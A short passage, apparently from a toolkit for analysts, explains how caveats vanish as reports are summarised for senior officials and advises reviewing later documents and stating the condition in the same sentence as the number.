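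Caveats can still disappear as officials summarise a report for their seniors, until only the central number remains. The toolkit advises analysts to ask to see later documents before they go out. Putting the condition and the number in the same sentence, as in "about 62% if the camera made no mistakes", also helps, because anyone who copies the sentence copies both.
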